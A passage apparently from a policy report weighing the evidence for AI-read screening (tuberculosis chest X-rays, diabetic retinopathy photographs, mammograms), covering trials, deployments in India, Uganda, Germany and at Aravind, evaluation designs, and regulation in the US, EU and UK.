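The share of initial cases found can exceed 100% because people keep falling ill during the programme. Across all eight programmes, those that found more cases than had existed at the start reduced tuberculosis, and those that found fewer had mixed results or none. This pattern is not proof, because there were only eight programmes and their designs were very different. It fits the chain, since ZAMSTAR reached too few people for the later steps to matter much. *Community-Wide Active Case Finding for Tuberculosis* (Coleman et al., 2024) reports that ZAMSTAR's screening found only about a quarter of the cases that laboratories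 diagnosed by microscopy in its communities.

In the Vietnamese trial, staff asked everyone for sputum and used X-rays only to investigate people with a positive result. About 42% of adults produced a sample each year. A CAD programme, by contrast, would miss anyone with tuberculosis and a low score. The trial is therefore not a close precedent for CAD, although Coleman and colleagues also describe it as one of X-ray screening.

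A rough calculation shows how much that difference could matter. *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* (2026) cites a review in which software-scored X-rays detected 62% of laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, with about 89% specificity. Among 100,000 adults with Viet Nam's starting prevalence, the software would flag about 11,200, compared with the 42,000 who gave sputum in the trial, and would miss about 150 of the 389 cases. If the Vietnamese communities had found 62% as many cases, the ratio in the last column would have been about 126%, close to the lowest figure among the programmes that worked (124%).

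CAD might prevent more than 62% of the transmission, because a lower threshold would catch more cases and, in Scott and colleagues' South African data, the people the software missed were less likely to be infectious. But there would be no clear reason to expect the 44% reduction from a CAD programme unless it also reached 80% of adults and screened every year. All eight programmes screened at least twice, so a van that visits a district once is a different intervention.

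The closest precedent for the CAD pathway is a much older programme in Kolin, Czechoslovakia. From 1961, staff there X-rayed about 95% of people over 14, regardless of symptoms, and took samples from those with suspicious images. Tuberculosis prevalence fell from 233 to 97 per 100,000 by 1966. Kolin had no comparison group, so some of that fall may have happened anyway, as it probably did in Viet Nam. The randomised evidence therefore comes from sputum testing, not from screening that starts with X-rays.

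### What decision models add

Decision models carry out the chain calculation in more detail. They simulate a population going through screening, diagnosis, treatment and later life, and add up the costs and years of healthy life under each strategy. Analysts can use them to compare strategies that no trial has compared, including dozens of thresholds or screening intervals, which would be too many to test in a trial. The UK NSC uses these models to weigh benefits, harms and costs together.

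These estimates are mainly useful for showing which assumption matters most. In the district with the old software, the estimate is 31 deaths prevented. Varying sensitivity from 70% to 90% changes the estimate from 27 to 34, and varying the share treated from 50% to 95% changes it from 17 to 32. Varying the number of patients who must be treated to prevent one death from five to 50 changes it from 61 to 6. Accuracy studies can narrow the range that comes from sensitivity, which is already the narrowest of the three.

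The benefit per patient is hard to estimate because it depends on when a clinic would otherwise have diagnosed each person and, for infections, on how many others that person would have infected before then.

Estimates of health benefit can depend heavily on the value assigned to each extra cancer detected. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) used a model to compare software reading mammograms alone with conventional reading by two radiologists. The software missed 85 cancers instead of 144 and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more, or about 18,700 dollars for each quality-adjusted life year gained. This implies a gain of about 72 such years, or 1.2 for each of the 59 extra cancers detected. If half of the 59 were overdiagnosed, the accuracy figures would not change, but the gain would be roughly half as large and the cost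 per year gained about 37,500 dollars, before counting the harm of unnecessary surgery.

Evidence on whole screening programmes does not establish the value of finding one more small tumour that only the software detected. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (2026) cites cohort studies in which women who took part in organised screening had 20% to 30% fewer deaths from breast cancer. That estimate is for mammography read by humans, and women who attend screening differ from those who do not.

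### The assumed link and the cost of waiting

Critics of linked evidence object that researchers usually measure the easy links and assume the weak one. Developers can test sensitivity on thousands of stored images in an afternoon, but checking whether patients took six months of tablets means visiting them. A model that combines a precise sensitivity estimate with a guess about treatment produces a result no more reliable than the guess, though reporting it to several decimal places can hide this. The objection applies even to the large tuberculosis programmes. Horsburgh and colleagues found no data in the reports on how many patients completed treatment, and relied on the good completion rates of tuberculosis programmes in general.

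Defenders reply that a ministry's decision to wait for a trial also harms people. Tuberculosis killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, according to *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (2026). The test may also be outdated by the time the trial reports, which Taylor-Phillips, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues (2020) note in *A framework to evaluate proposals to change a screening test* is often the case with screening trials.

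The reply is persuasive where the software finds disease that treatment trials have already covered, such as bacteria in the sputum or advanced retinopathy. A ministry that can treat these patients has little reason to wait for a screening trial. The reply is much less persuasive for small breast tumours or thyroid nodules, where waiting may spare people operations they do not need. It also does not help a ministry whose clinics cannot treat their existing patients. In the imaginary district, a year's delay leads to 31 more deaths if 90% of confirmed patients start treatment, and three more if 9% do. In the 9% case, the ministry could save more people by repairing its clinics first.

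Few ministries can buy enough X-ray machines to reach every district in the same year, so some districts will usually go first regardless of the evidence. Choosing them by lottery does not lengthen the average wait, and it creates the unscreened comparison group that linked evidence lacks. Norway introduced breast screening in stages, though not by lottery, so researchers could compare areas with and without it over the same years. They attributed only about a third of the fall in breast cancer deaths among screened women to screening, because deaths had also fallen in areas still waiting for it, as breast cancer care improved.

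## What deployed programmes have shown

Norway could estimate the effect of its breast screening programme because screening reached some areas later than others. Most ministries that buy screening software have no such comparison group and instead publish counts, usually of images read or cases found. These counts don't measure how many people live longer, keep their sight or avoid infection because of the programme.

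### Retinal photographs at Aravind

Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India agreed in 2018 to use Google's retinal software. By the time Brant and colleagues evaluated the software, it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu.

To check the software's accuracy, the researchers, some of them Google staff, drew images at random about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The sample had 4,537 images, one per patient, from a little under 1% of the people screened. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image. The random sample included images that the software had classified as normal, so the study avoided the verification bias that weakened the Ugandan and Zambian studies.

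Among images clear enough to grade, the software detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages closest to blindness, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the four cases it missed as moderate disease, which Aravind also refers, so all 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease would have been referred. With so few patients, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%. When the researchers also counted swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease would have missed a referral.

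These figures are probably slightly too good. Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which removes the hardest ones.

Unreadable images created most of the extra work. The software could not grade 947 of the 4,537 images (21%), and the ophthalmologists could not grade 596. Aravind refers people with unreadable images, which protects them from a false all-clear but adds to the eye clinic's workload. The software also graded 674 images as moderate or worse, bringing the total to at least 1,621 images requiring referral, or 36% of the sample. The share of patients may differ, because technicians took up to three photographs of each eye and one unreadable eye was enough for a referral.

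The sample was also too small to catch a temporary fault. It contained about eight patients with severe or proliferative disease per quarter, so if sensitivity had dropped to 80% for three months, the researchers would have expected only one or two misses, which could easily have been chance.

Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease, based on applying the sample's 3.7% prevalence to 600,000 people. They did not report how many reached treatment. If people attended their referral appointments at the same rate as the Rwandan patients who got their results immediately, about 11,400 went. Some would have been referred anyway, because ophthalmologists examined every patient at Aravind's hospitals and remotely reviewed cases from its smaller vision centres. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the software without a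 full eye examination. Still, the programme has probably saved some people's sight, since about half of eyes with untreated severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

Google has licensed the model to three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, they aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years in India and Thailand, once they have local approval. That averages 600,000 a year, as many as the software had supported in total when Google announced the plan. The announcement includes no target for the number of people treated. The model's accuracy at Aravind may not carry over to new sites, since another company's software found only 63% of referable eyes in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, which used handheld cameras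 in people's homes.

Punjab's government-backed eye pilot compared products on local patients before installing one. Duggal and colleagues ran the comparison from March to June 2021, and the camera went into the Moga health centre in February 2022. The chosen product had a sensitivity of 68%, well below the 85% benchmark in the US trial of an earlier retinal product. Its maker followed the advice of the project's oversight committee and trained it before installation to grade the stages of retinopathy and swelling at the centre of the retina. By contrast, MadhuNetrAI was used to screen patients in nine states from October 2024, before its accuracy study came out in 2025.

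### Cases found in India's tuberculosis campaign

India's health ministry began a tuberculosis campaign in 347 priority districts on 7 December 2024 and later extended it nationwide, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India Speeding Towards TB Elimination* (2026). According to official totals reported in Webindia123's *India makes major strides towards TB elimination* (2026), by 8 November 2026 the campaign had covered 250 million people, taken 110 million chest X-rays and run 30 million molecular tests. It had identified 4.86 million people with tuberculosis, 1.5 million of them without symptoms.

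The total of 110 million X-rays does not separate out the ones read by software. In March 2026 the government had just over 500 hand-held X-ray units with AI and was delivering 1,500 more. At 87 people a day, the most that the Manila truck could screen, 500 units would need almost seven years to take that many X-rays, so other machines probably took most of them. Software also reads some of the images from other machines. The Week's *AI-driven tools used for TB screening under 100-day intensified campaign* (2025) quotes a minister as saying that eight states and territories use a program called DeepCXR.

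The 4.86 million are cases found, some of which may not be additional. A case is additional if nobody would have diagnosed it without the campaign. Suppose clinics in a district diagnose 1,000 people a year, and a van then finds 300. If the clinics still diagnose 1,000, total notifications (cases health workers report to the government) rise to 1,300 and all 300 are additional. If the clinics diagnose only 750 because the van reached some of their patients first, notifications rise to 1,050 and only 50 are additional. The clinics would have found the other 250 anyway, though the earlier diagnosis may have helped those people and their families.

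India's totals allow a rough version of this check. NDTV reports that 2.618 million people were diagnosed with TB in 2024. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Update on TB-Mukt Bharat Abhiyan* (2025) gives national notifications for the first 77 days of the campaign, and Lokmat Times reports the number diagnosed from January to October 2025. For the state of Uttar Pradesh, the 2024 total comes from ThePrint's *AI-enabled handheld X-ray machines helping in early TB detection*, and the 2026 campaign figure comes from Banerjee (2026), in *Uttar Pradesh Health Alert*.

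| | Cases | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| India, all of 2024 | 2,618,000 | 2.62 million |
| India, first 77 days of the campaign | 510,000 | 2.42 million |
| India, January to October 2025 | 2,260,000 | 2.71 million |
| Campaign's own count, December 2024 to November 2026 | 4,864,000 | 2.53 million |
| Uttar Pradesh, all of 2024 | 680,000 | 680,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 77 days of the 2026 campaign | 143,000 | 678,000 |

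The campaign recorded cases at almost the same rate as they were diagnosed across India the year before, so its count probably includes most of the people who went to a clinic with a cough. In Uttar Pradesh, the 143,000 cases are 4.6% of the 3.1 million people screened, a far higher yield than community X-ray screening usually gives.

Nationally, diagnoses in 2025 ran at an annual rate about 95,000 above the 2024 total, a rise of 3.6%. The number of additional cases found could be larger, because official estimates show new tuberculosis falling by about 2.6% a year since 2015, and notifications might otherwise have fallen too. It could also be smaller, because notifications would rise if more private doctors began reporting patients they already treat. Private doctors supplied more than 36% of notifications in 2024.

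The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare said that 285,000 people with tuberculosis but no symptoms, found in the campaign's first 100 days, "might have otherwise gone undetected". By the official estimate, 2.7 million people in India developed tuberculosis in 2024, which leaves only about 80,000 undiagnosed. The campaign has since found people without symptoms at a rate of about 780,000 a year. Without screening, most of them might have developed symptoms and sought care, or the estimate of undiagnosed disease may be much too low.

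Others may have recovered untreated or never had the disease. If the molecular test gave a false positive in 0.8% of people, the upper figure from the Ugandan screening data, 30 million tests would produce more than 200,000 false cases. Prokerala's *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015* (2026) reports that WHO is reviewing India's figures and expects to update the trend in new cases in early 2027, which may give a better estimate of undiagnosed disease.

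According to the official release, the programme, which includes AI-read X-rays, has cut the tuberculosis death rate by 38% since 2015. Most of that fall came before the campaign, with the estimated rate dropping from 28 per 100,000 in 2015 to 21 in 2024. Deaths also fell by 35% worldwide over the decade. The latest estimate, 18 per 100,000 for 2025, is a large drop for one year and could partly reflect the campaign. But WHO recalculates these estimates every year, so figures from different reports are not strictly comparable.

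The release also reports that 94% of patients with drug-susceptible tuberculosis complete treatment successfully. Finding more people with mild disease would raise that percentage even if treatment were no better.

### Evaluations in Delhi and Uganda

The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) describes the most detailed evaluation of Indian community screening. Staff from Delhi's health and tuberculosis programmes and the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease carried it out, so the evaluation is only partly independent. Between July 2025 and March 2026, teams X-rayed 168,568 people aged 15 and over in 349 slum clusters, whether or not they had symptoms. Software from Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them, and 16,866 (92%) completed a molecular test. The tests confirmed tuberculosis in 877 people, which is 0.52% of those screened and one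 case for every 19 tests.

Staff got 92% of flagged people tested, a good result, by collecting sputum at the screening site. The Pioneer mentions no comparison group, though, and gives no total notifications for the clusters. About 1.83 million people live there, and at the national rate of 187 new cases per 100,000 a year, about 2,600 would have fallen ill in nine months. If all 877 cases were additional, notifications would have risen by up to a third, and that rise should be visible in the clusters' registers. A lasting fall in tuberculosis is less likely, because the teams reached about 9% of residents, whereas the successful Vietnamese trial reached 80% each year.

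The evidence for India's cough app, Cough Against TB, is much thinner. The app analyses a three-second recording of a cough and, according to its developer, Wadhwani AI, the symptoms people report. The Press Information Bureau says that the app has screened 162,000 people and found 12% to 16% more cases than conventional methods, but does not describe the comparison.

An increase in yield means little without the number of extra tests. Suppose testing 10,000 people referred by a symptom questionnaire finds 200 cases, and testing another 5,000 referred by the app finds 28. The app has raised the yield by 14%, but testing 5,000 people picked at random from Delhi's slums would have found about 26. No independent evaluation of the app appears to have been published. The Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* reports areas under the curve from 0.69 to 0.95 for other cough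 software.

At the start of 2026, Uganda had 95 mobile X-ray units with software that reads the images, enough to serve more than half of its districts, according to HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists. The newest 14, paid for with US support, use Qure.ai's software and go to hotspots such as Kampala and Karamoja. Health officials say that earlier US-supported units screened more than 150,000 people and found over 4,600 cases. That yield of about 3% is four times what Sung and colleagues found in their tents, so many of these people were probably already ill.

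In *Community tuberculosis screening, testing and care, Uganda*, Turyahabwe, Bamuloba and colleagues measured additional cases for another kind of screening. Village health teams went from door to door in two national campaigns in Uganda in 2022. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, the notification rate rose from 48.1 to 59.5 per 100,000 in the first campaign and from 45.0 to 71.6 in the second.

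This is the right outcome to measure, but the comparison is weak. In a population of about 44 million, the increases amount to roughly 5,100 and 11,800 people, while the campaigns confirmed tuberculosis in only 4,043 and 8,121. Some of the difference may be patients whom doctors treated without a laboratory result. Notifications may also have been rising anyway, since the earlier quarters were during the COVID-19 pandemic.

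### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

The German PRAIM study had a comparison group, but radiologists' choices determined which women were in it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used data from 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme. At least one radiologist used AI software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and neither radiologist used it for the 201,079 women in the comparison group.

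The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before choosing how to read the images. Some read those tagged normal in the software maker's viewer, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program often had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss suspicious images with colleagues. As a result, the software group started with fewer cancers to find, with 59.4% of its mammograms tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

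Separating the mammograms by tag shows how much this matters.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With software | Without software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | 20 cancers against 25 |
| Not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 | +25% |
| All women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| All women, with the same mix of tags in both groups | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Eisemann and colleagues' model | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |

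The model adjusts for the tags and for differences between pairs of radiologists, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The adjustment reversed the result for recalls. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 women in the software group and 38.4 in the other group; after adjustment, the rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The adjustment is reasonable, because some pairs of radiologists recall more women and may have used the software more. But the finding that software detects more cancers without more recalls depends on this adjustment.

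A tag with two values cannot record everything a radiologist sees. If radiologists switched programs whenever an untagged image showed an obvious tumour, the comparison group would contain extra cancers and the model would understate the software's benefit. If they used the software for images they found difficult, the model could overstate or understate the benefit.

Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by analysing a made-up intervention that could not have had any effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring about large biases, but a bias of several percentage points is still possible.

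The software's alerts provide evidence that does not depend on comparing the groups. When a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists who accepted these alerts went on to find 204 cancers, about 0.8 per 1,000 women. The second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway, but the software very probably increased the number of cancers found.

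Whether those women benefited is much less certain. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in the model, 0.6 was confined to the milk ducts, the type more likely to be harmless. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, and detection of the most aggressive invasive cancers fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. In the randomised MASAI trial, by contrast, the gain was in invasive cancers. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which will need two to three years of follow-up. Eisemann and colleagues call for urgent efforts to put the software into screening guidelines, which is premature on these results alone.

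### Learning from a roll-out

Randomly assigning each mammogram to one viewer or the other in the PRAIM software would have removed the selection problem with little extra effort. Districts can be randomised too. India's campaign started in some districts before others, but the ministry chose the first 347 because they were a priority, so they differed from the rest from the start.

Suppose the ministry had drawn lots among the 347, so that half started in December and the other half a year later. If annual notifications rose from 200 to 250 per 100,000 in the early group and from 200 to 230 in the waiting group, screening would account for 20 of the early group's extra 50. Better reporting by private doctors, or anything else that affected both groups, would account for the other 30.

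A delay of a year may be too short to detect a change in deaths. Analysts also have to compare districts that have just started screening with districts still waiting, not with those that started earlier. Notifications in an early district may already be falling because infectious people found by screening have been cured, so using it as the comparison would make the newest programmes look more productive than they are.

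Analysts can estimate the effect of a programme that has already started everywhere by comparing people who score just above its threshold with people who score just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but those just above get a sputum test and those just below usually don't. If those just above have fewer deaths in the following year, the test and the treatment after it are the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works only if staff cannot alter scores and nothing else changes at the threshold. Where people with symptoms get a test whatever their score, as in Manila, the difference in testing between the groups is smaller, and analysts have to allow for it.

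This design needs very large numbers. In Manila, 820 people scored within four points of 32, and only 19 of them tested positive, too few to show a difference in deaths. India has far more X-rays. Suppose software scored enough of them to put 500,000 people just above the threshold and 500,000 just below, that 2% of each group had tuberculosis, and that treating ten people prevented one death. There would then be up to 1,000 fewer deaths above the threshold. If about 5,000 people in each group died of all causes, a difference of 1,000 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The programme would have to link each score to a death record, and the result would apply only to people near the threshold, the group a ministry needs to know about when it considers moving the threshold.

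Neither design measures how many cases the software misses, which requires testing some of the people it clears. In Delhi, the software cleared 150,191 people. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, it missed about 150 cases and its sensitivity was about 85%. If 0.3% did, it missed about 450 and its sensitivity was about 66%. Testing 10,000 of the cleared people should find about 10 cases in the first situation and 30 in the second, which is enough to tell them apart. This would add 60% to the number of tests in Delhi, but only one test for every 3,000 across India.

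A programme can estimate missed cases more precisely with the same number of tests by concentrating them where missed cases are likely. It might test one in ten of the people who scored just below the threshold and one in 200 of those with lower scores, then multiply the cases found in each group by ten and 200 respectively. Aravind could similarly grade more of the images that its software classified as mild, where missed severe cases are most likely.

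Programmes can also check software before it affects anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that NHS sites ran Google's mammography software on 9,266 live cases without using its results, and found that they had to reset its threshold. A programme that runs its software this way for the first few weeks, and again after every update or change of machine, can correct such a fault before anyone is wrongly sent home.

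## Regulators in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China

A regulator usually has to approve software for sale before a screening programme can try it on its own patients. Regulators differ in who examines the product, what evidence they ask for and what they expect after the sale. Retinal software allows a fair comparison because makers have taken similar products through the American, European, British and Chinese systems.

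### The 2018 American decision

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a medical device. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a retinopathy result without a clinician checking the image. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that staff at an ordinary clinic photograph a patient's eyes, upload the images to a server and get one of two results within minutes. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the test is negative and should be repeated in a year.

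The company applied on 12 January 2018 and received the FDA's decision on 11 April, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. It used the De Novo route, for low- to moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent. The FDA put the software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

The main evidence was a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Staff with no experience of retinal cameras took the photographs after a few hours' training. A specialist reading centre graded wider, more detailed images of the same eyes and scans that show swelling, so the reference standard did not depend on the photographs the software read. The analysis covered the 819 people with complete results. Retinal Physician gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more than mild retinopathy.

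If 100 of 1,000 such patients had more than mild disease, the software would flag 87 of them and wrongly flag 84 of the others, so about half of the referrals would be necessary. It would miss the other 13 people with disease, who would not be screened again for a year. This is a good result for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, but less good for those who already see an eye doctor every year. More than a third of American adults with diabetes do not keep up with the recommended examinations.

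The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see who kept their sight. It was also too small to estimate accuracy precisely for the most dangerous disease. If 3.7% of the 900 people had severe or proliferative retinopathy, as in the Aravind sample, about 33 people had it. A product that misses 3% of these cases would be expected to miss about one of the 33, and a product that misses 10% would be expected to miss about three. Chance could easily hide that difference.

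### Later American products

The 2018 decision also created a category that other makers could join. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* notes that IDx-DR became a "predicate" for later devices. To use the FDA's 510(k) route, a maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the category as prescription software that evaluates eye images for diagnostic screening. For the whole category, the FDA requires, among other things, clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use.

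EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, followed in 2020 with a reported sensitivity of 95.5%, and Aeye Health's product followed in November 2022. Innolitics' *K221183* records that Aeye Health's clearance covers one camera, the Topcon NW400, which IDx-DR's clearance also names. Tying the software to a camera is a sensible response to the equipment problems found in mammography and cervical studies, but these decisions give little assurance to a clinic using a cheap handheld camera.

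Regulators can accept less new evidence for an update. For the revised IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in June 2021, the maker submitted a study showing that untrained operators could take good enough images with the new screens. For accuracy, it relied on the 2018 trial, according to Innolitics' *K203629*. This is reasonable when the main change is to the steps that staff follow, but it would be risky for a new algorithm, since one update to Lunit's chest X-ray software nearly doubled the median score.

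Since 2022, US law has let makers agree future updates with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks if something goes wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release those updates without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software for a second camera and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 87% on images it has set aside. This is better than leaving the software unchanged for years or updating it without an agreed test. But the maker runs the tests on images it has chosen, so a screening programme still needs to check the new version on its own patients.

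In late 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of image-reading software, petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale if the maker already had clearance for a similar product. The petition covered software for X-rays, mammograms and scans, not retinal photographs. It relies on problems coming to light after sale, and American rules are not good at finding the ones that matter most in screening. Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a patient wrongly cleared of retinopathy may lose her sight years later, and neither she nor her clinic is likely to trace the loss to one reading.

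### The European Union and the CE mark

A company that wants to sell retinal software in the European Union applies to a notified body, normally a private company that a national authority has approved, rather than to a government agency. European rules sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by rising risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and retinal software is usually class IIa or IIb. For these classes, the notified body examines the maker's clinical evidence and quality controls, and the maker pays for the assessment. If the notified body is satisfied, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

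EU law requires a clinical benefit, but its definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker can meet the requirement by showing that its software detects disease accurately. The law sets no minimum sensitivity for retinal software and does not require a trial in clinics. The notified body's assessment of products in these classes is generally not public, so a ministry cannot read the evidence as it can read the FDA's summary of IDx-DR.

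The London comparison of eight products shows that CE-marked software can vary widely in performance. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, according to Retinal Physician. The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85%, so at least one CE-marked product would fall short of that standard. The products' effect on workload varied even more. Across the 2.2 million people England screens each year, the best product would remove about 1.7 million visits from the human graders' queue, and the worst about 572,000.

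Makers must keep collecting evidence after sale and write safety reports at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for class IIb. Certificates last at most five years. The requirements are formally stricter than the American ones, but the company that sells the product still does most of the measuring.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in devices that a notified body must assess. The duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains, an amending regulation published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Software bought for a state screening programme may fall under the 2030 date.

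Products already on the market do not have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A maker with an ageing algorithm therefore has a reason to release a major update before the deadline or, once it has passed, to delay one.

The AI Act's duties may also be reduced before they take effect. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Neither the AI Act nor device law would require evidence that screening with the software improves health.

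### British permission to sell

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK and accepts the CE mark, so a European certificate is usually enough to sell retinal software there.

The MHRA is changing how it regulates AI devices. In 2026, a National Commission led by doctors concluded that regulators rely too much on a single assessment before sale and should monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October. The MHRA promised draft guidance on software updates by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify AI devices.

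One of the recommendations is staged authorisation, in which a new product would start under restrictions and have to qualify for wider use. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. For screening, the early stage would need to include checking some of the people the software clears.

### The committee that decides about screening

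Legal permission to sell a product is not enough for an NHS screening programme to adopt it. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS in all four UK countries on whether to start, stop or substantially change a programme. It assesses whether a programme does more good than harm at a reasonable cost. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) confirms that the committee also considers major changes to existing programmes.

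In 2024 the committee received a proposal to let software replace the first human grader in England's diabetic eye programme. At present a first grader looks at every set of photographs. A second grader looks at those that seem to show disease and at a random 10% of those that seem normal, and a third settles disagreements. Under the proposal, people would see everything the software flagged or could not read, plus 10% of what it cleared.

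External reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee assessed the proposal to use automated grading in diabetic eye screening on accuracy, effect on patients and services, and cost (*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, 2026). Of the eight products in the London study, three (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC's software) were as sensitive as human graders for referable disease, with no sign of lower sensitivity in any age or ethnic group. The other five were less sensitive. The first three were less specific than the graders, so they would send more normal images to the next reader.

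The comparison was somewhat biased against the software. When the first grader sees no disease, nobody checks 90% of those images again, so disease that only the software finds usually counts as a false alarm. The reviewers noticed this bias and still thought the accuracy was adequate for moderate to severe disease.

The evidence on the other two points was very limited. The reviewers found no randomised trial that compared a programme using software as the first grader with one using only people. They relied on four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States, which measured outcomes such as attendance and referrals but not sight loss or quality of life. They found no British study of cost-effectiveness published since 2020, although Retinal Physician cites an estimated saving of £8 million to £10 million a year. That is about £4 for each person screened, a small saving that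 extra false alarms could reduce.

The reviewers therefore judged that some products met the accuracy criteria, but that the criteria on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness were not met. They recommended an in-service evaluation, in which NHS centres would use the better products on real patients while measuring errors, workload and cost. In May 2026 the UK NSC still did not recommend automated grading, and it asked for comments on the review until 3 August (UK NSC, 2026).

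This caution means graders still spend time on images that software could clear. The evidence for the software is already strong for advanced disease. The eight products detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative retinopathy in London, compared with 96.4% for the first human graders. But accuracy on stored images does not show how the second graders would behave. If the software sent them many more normal eyes, they might become less careful with the diseased ones.

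An in-service evaluation can measure how often software clears visits where the patient has referable disease, and it needs little extra work because the quality check already exists. If software cleared 1.7 million visits a year, a 10% check would cover 170,000 of them. Even if only one in 1,000 cleared visits involved referable disease, graders would find about 170 cases.

Scotland has used software as the first grader in its national retinopathy screening programme since 2011. The reviewers found that this older program, iGradingM, was less sensitive than human graders for any retinopathy. That comparison includes very mild disease, where a miss may do little harm if the patient returns for the next screen. Scotland's neighbour has the same advisory committee but still uses human graders.

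### Breast screening and the EDITH trial

The UK NSC has taken the same position on mammograms. Its review, *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, recommended against using AI in the NHS programme and noted the risk of overdiagnosis. In *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), the committee said it might reconsider if the software could replace scarce experts, cost less, or find more early cancers without causing unnecessary investigations.

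EDITH, a trial that could supply this evidence, began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026, more than six months later than planned. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, sets a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres. Chance decides which of three methods a centre uses on each clinic day:

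| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard care | Two human experts |
| Software as second reader | One expert, then software |
| Software first | One expert if the software rates cancer unlikely, two if it rates cancer likely |

In every group, people make the final decision about recalling a woman. The investigators randomly allocate one product to each centre, and a later sub-study will compare products across makes of mammography machine. Women whose images the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, stay in the group they were randomly assigned to. The results will therefore describe each method as the NHS would run it.

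The two main outcomes are the share of women recalled and the share found to have cancer. The investigators will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000 women. They regard one extra cancer found per 1,000 as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from the Swedish MASAI trial. More than two million British women are screened each year, so those rates would mean about 4,000 extra recalls and 2,000 extra cancers found.

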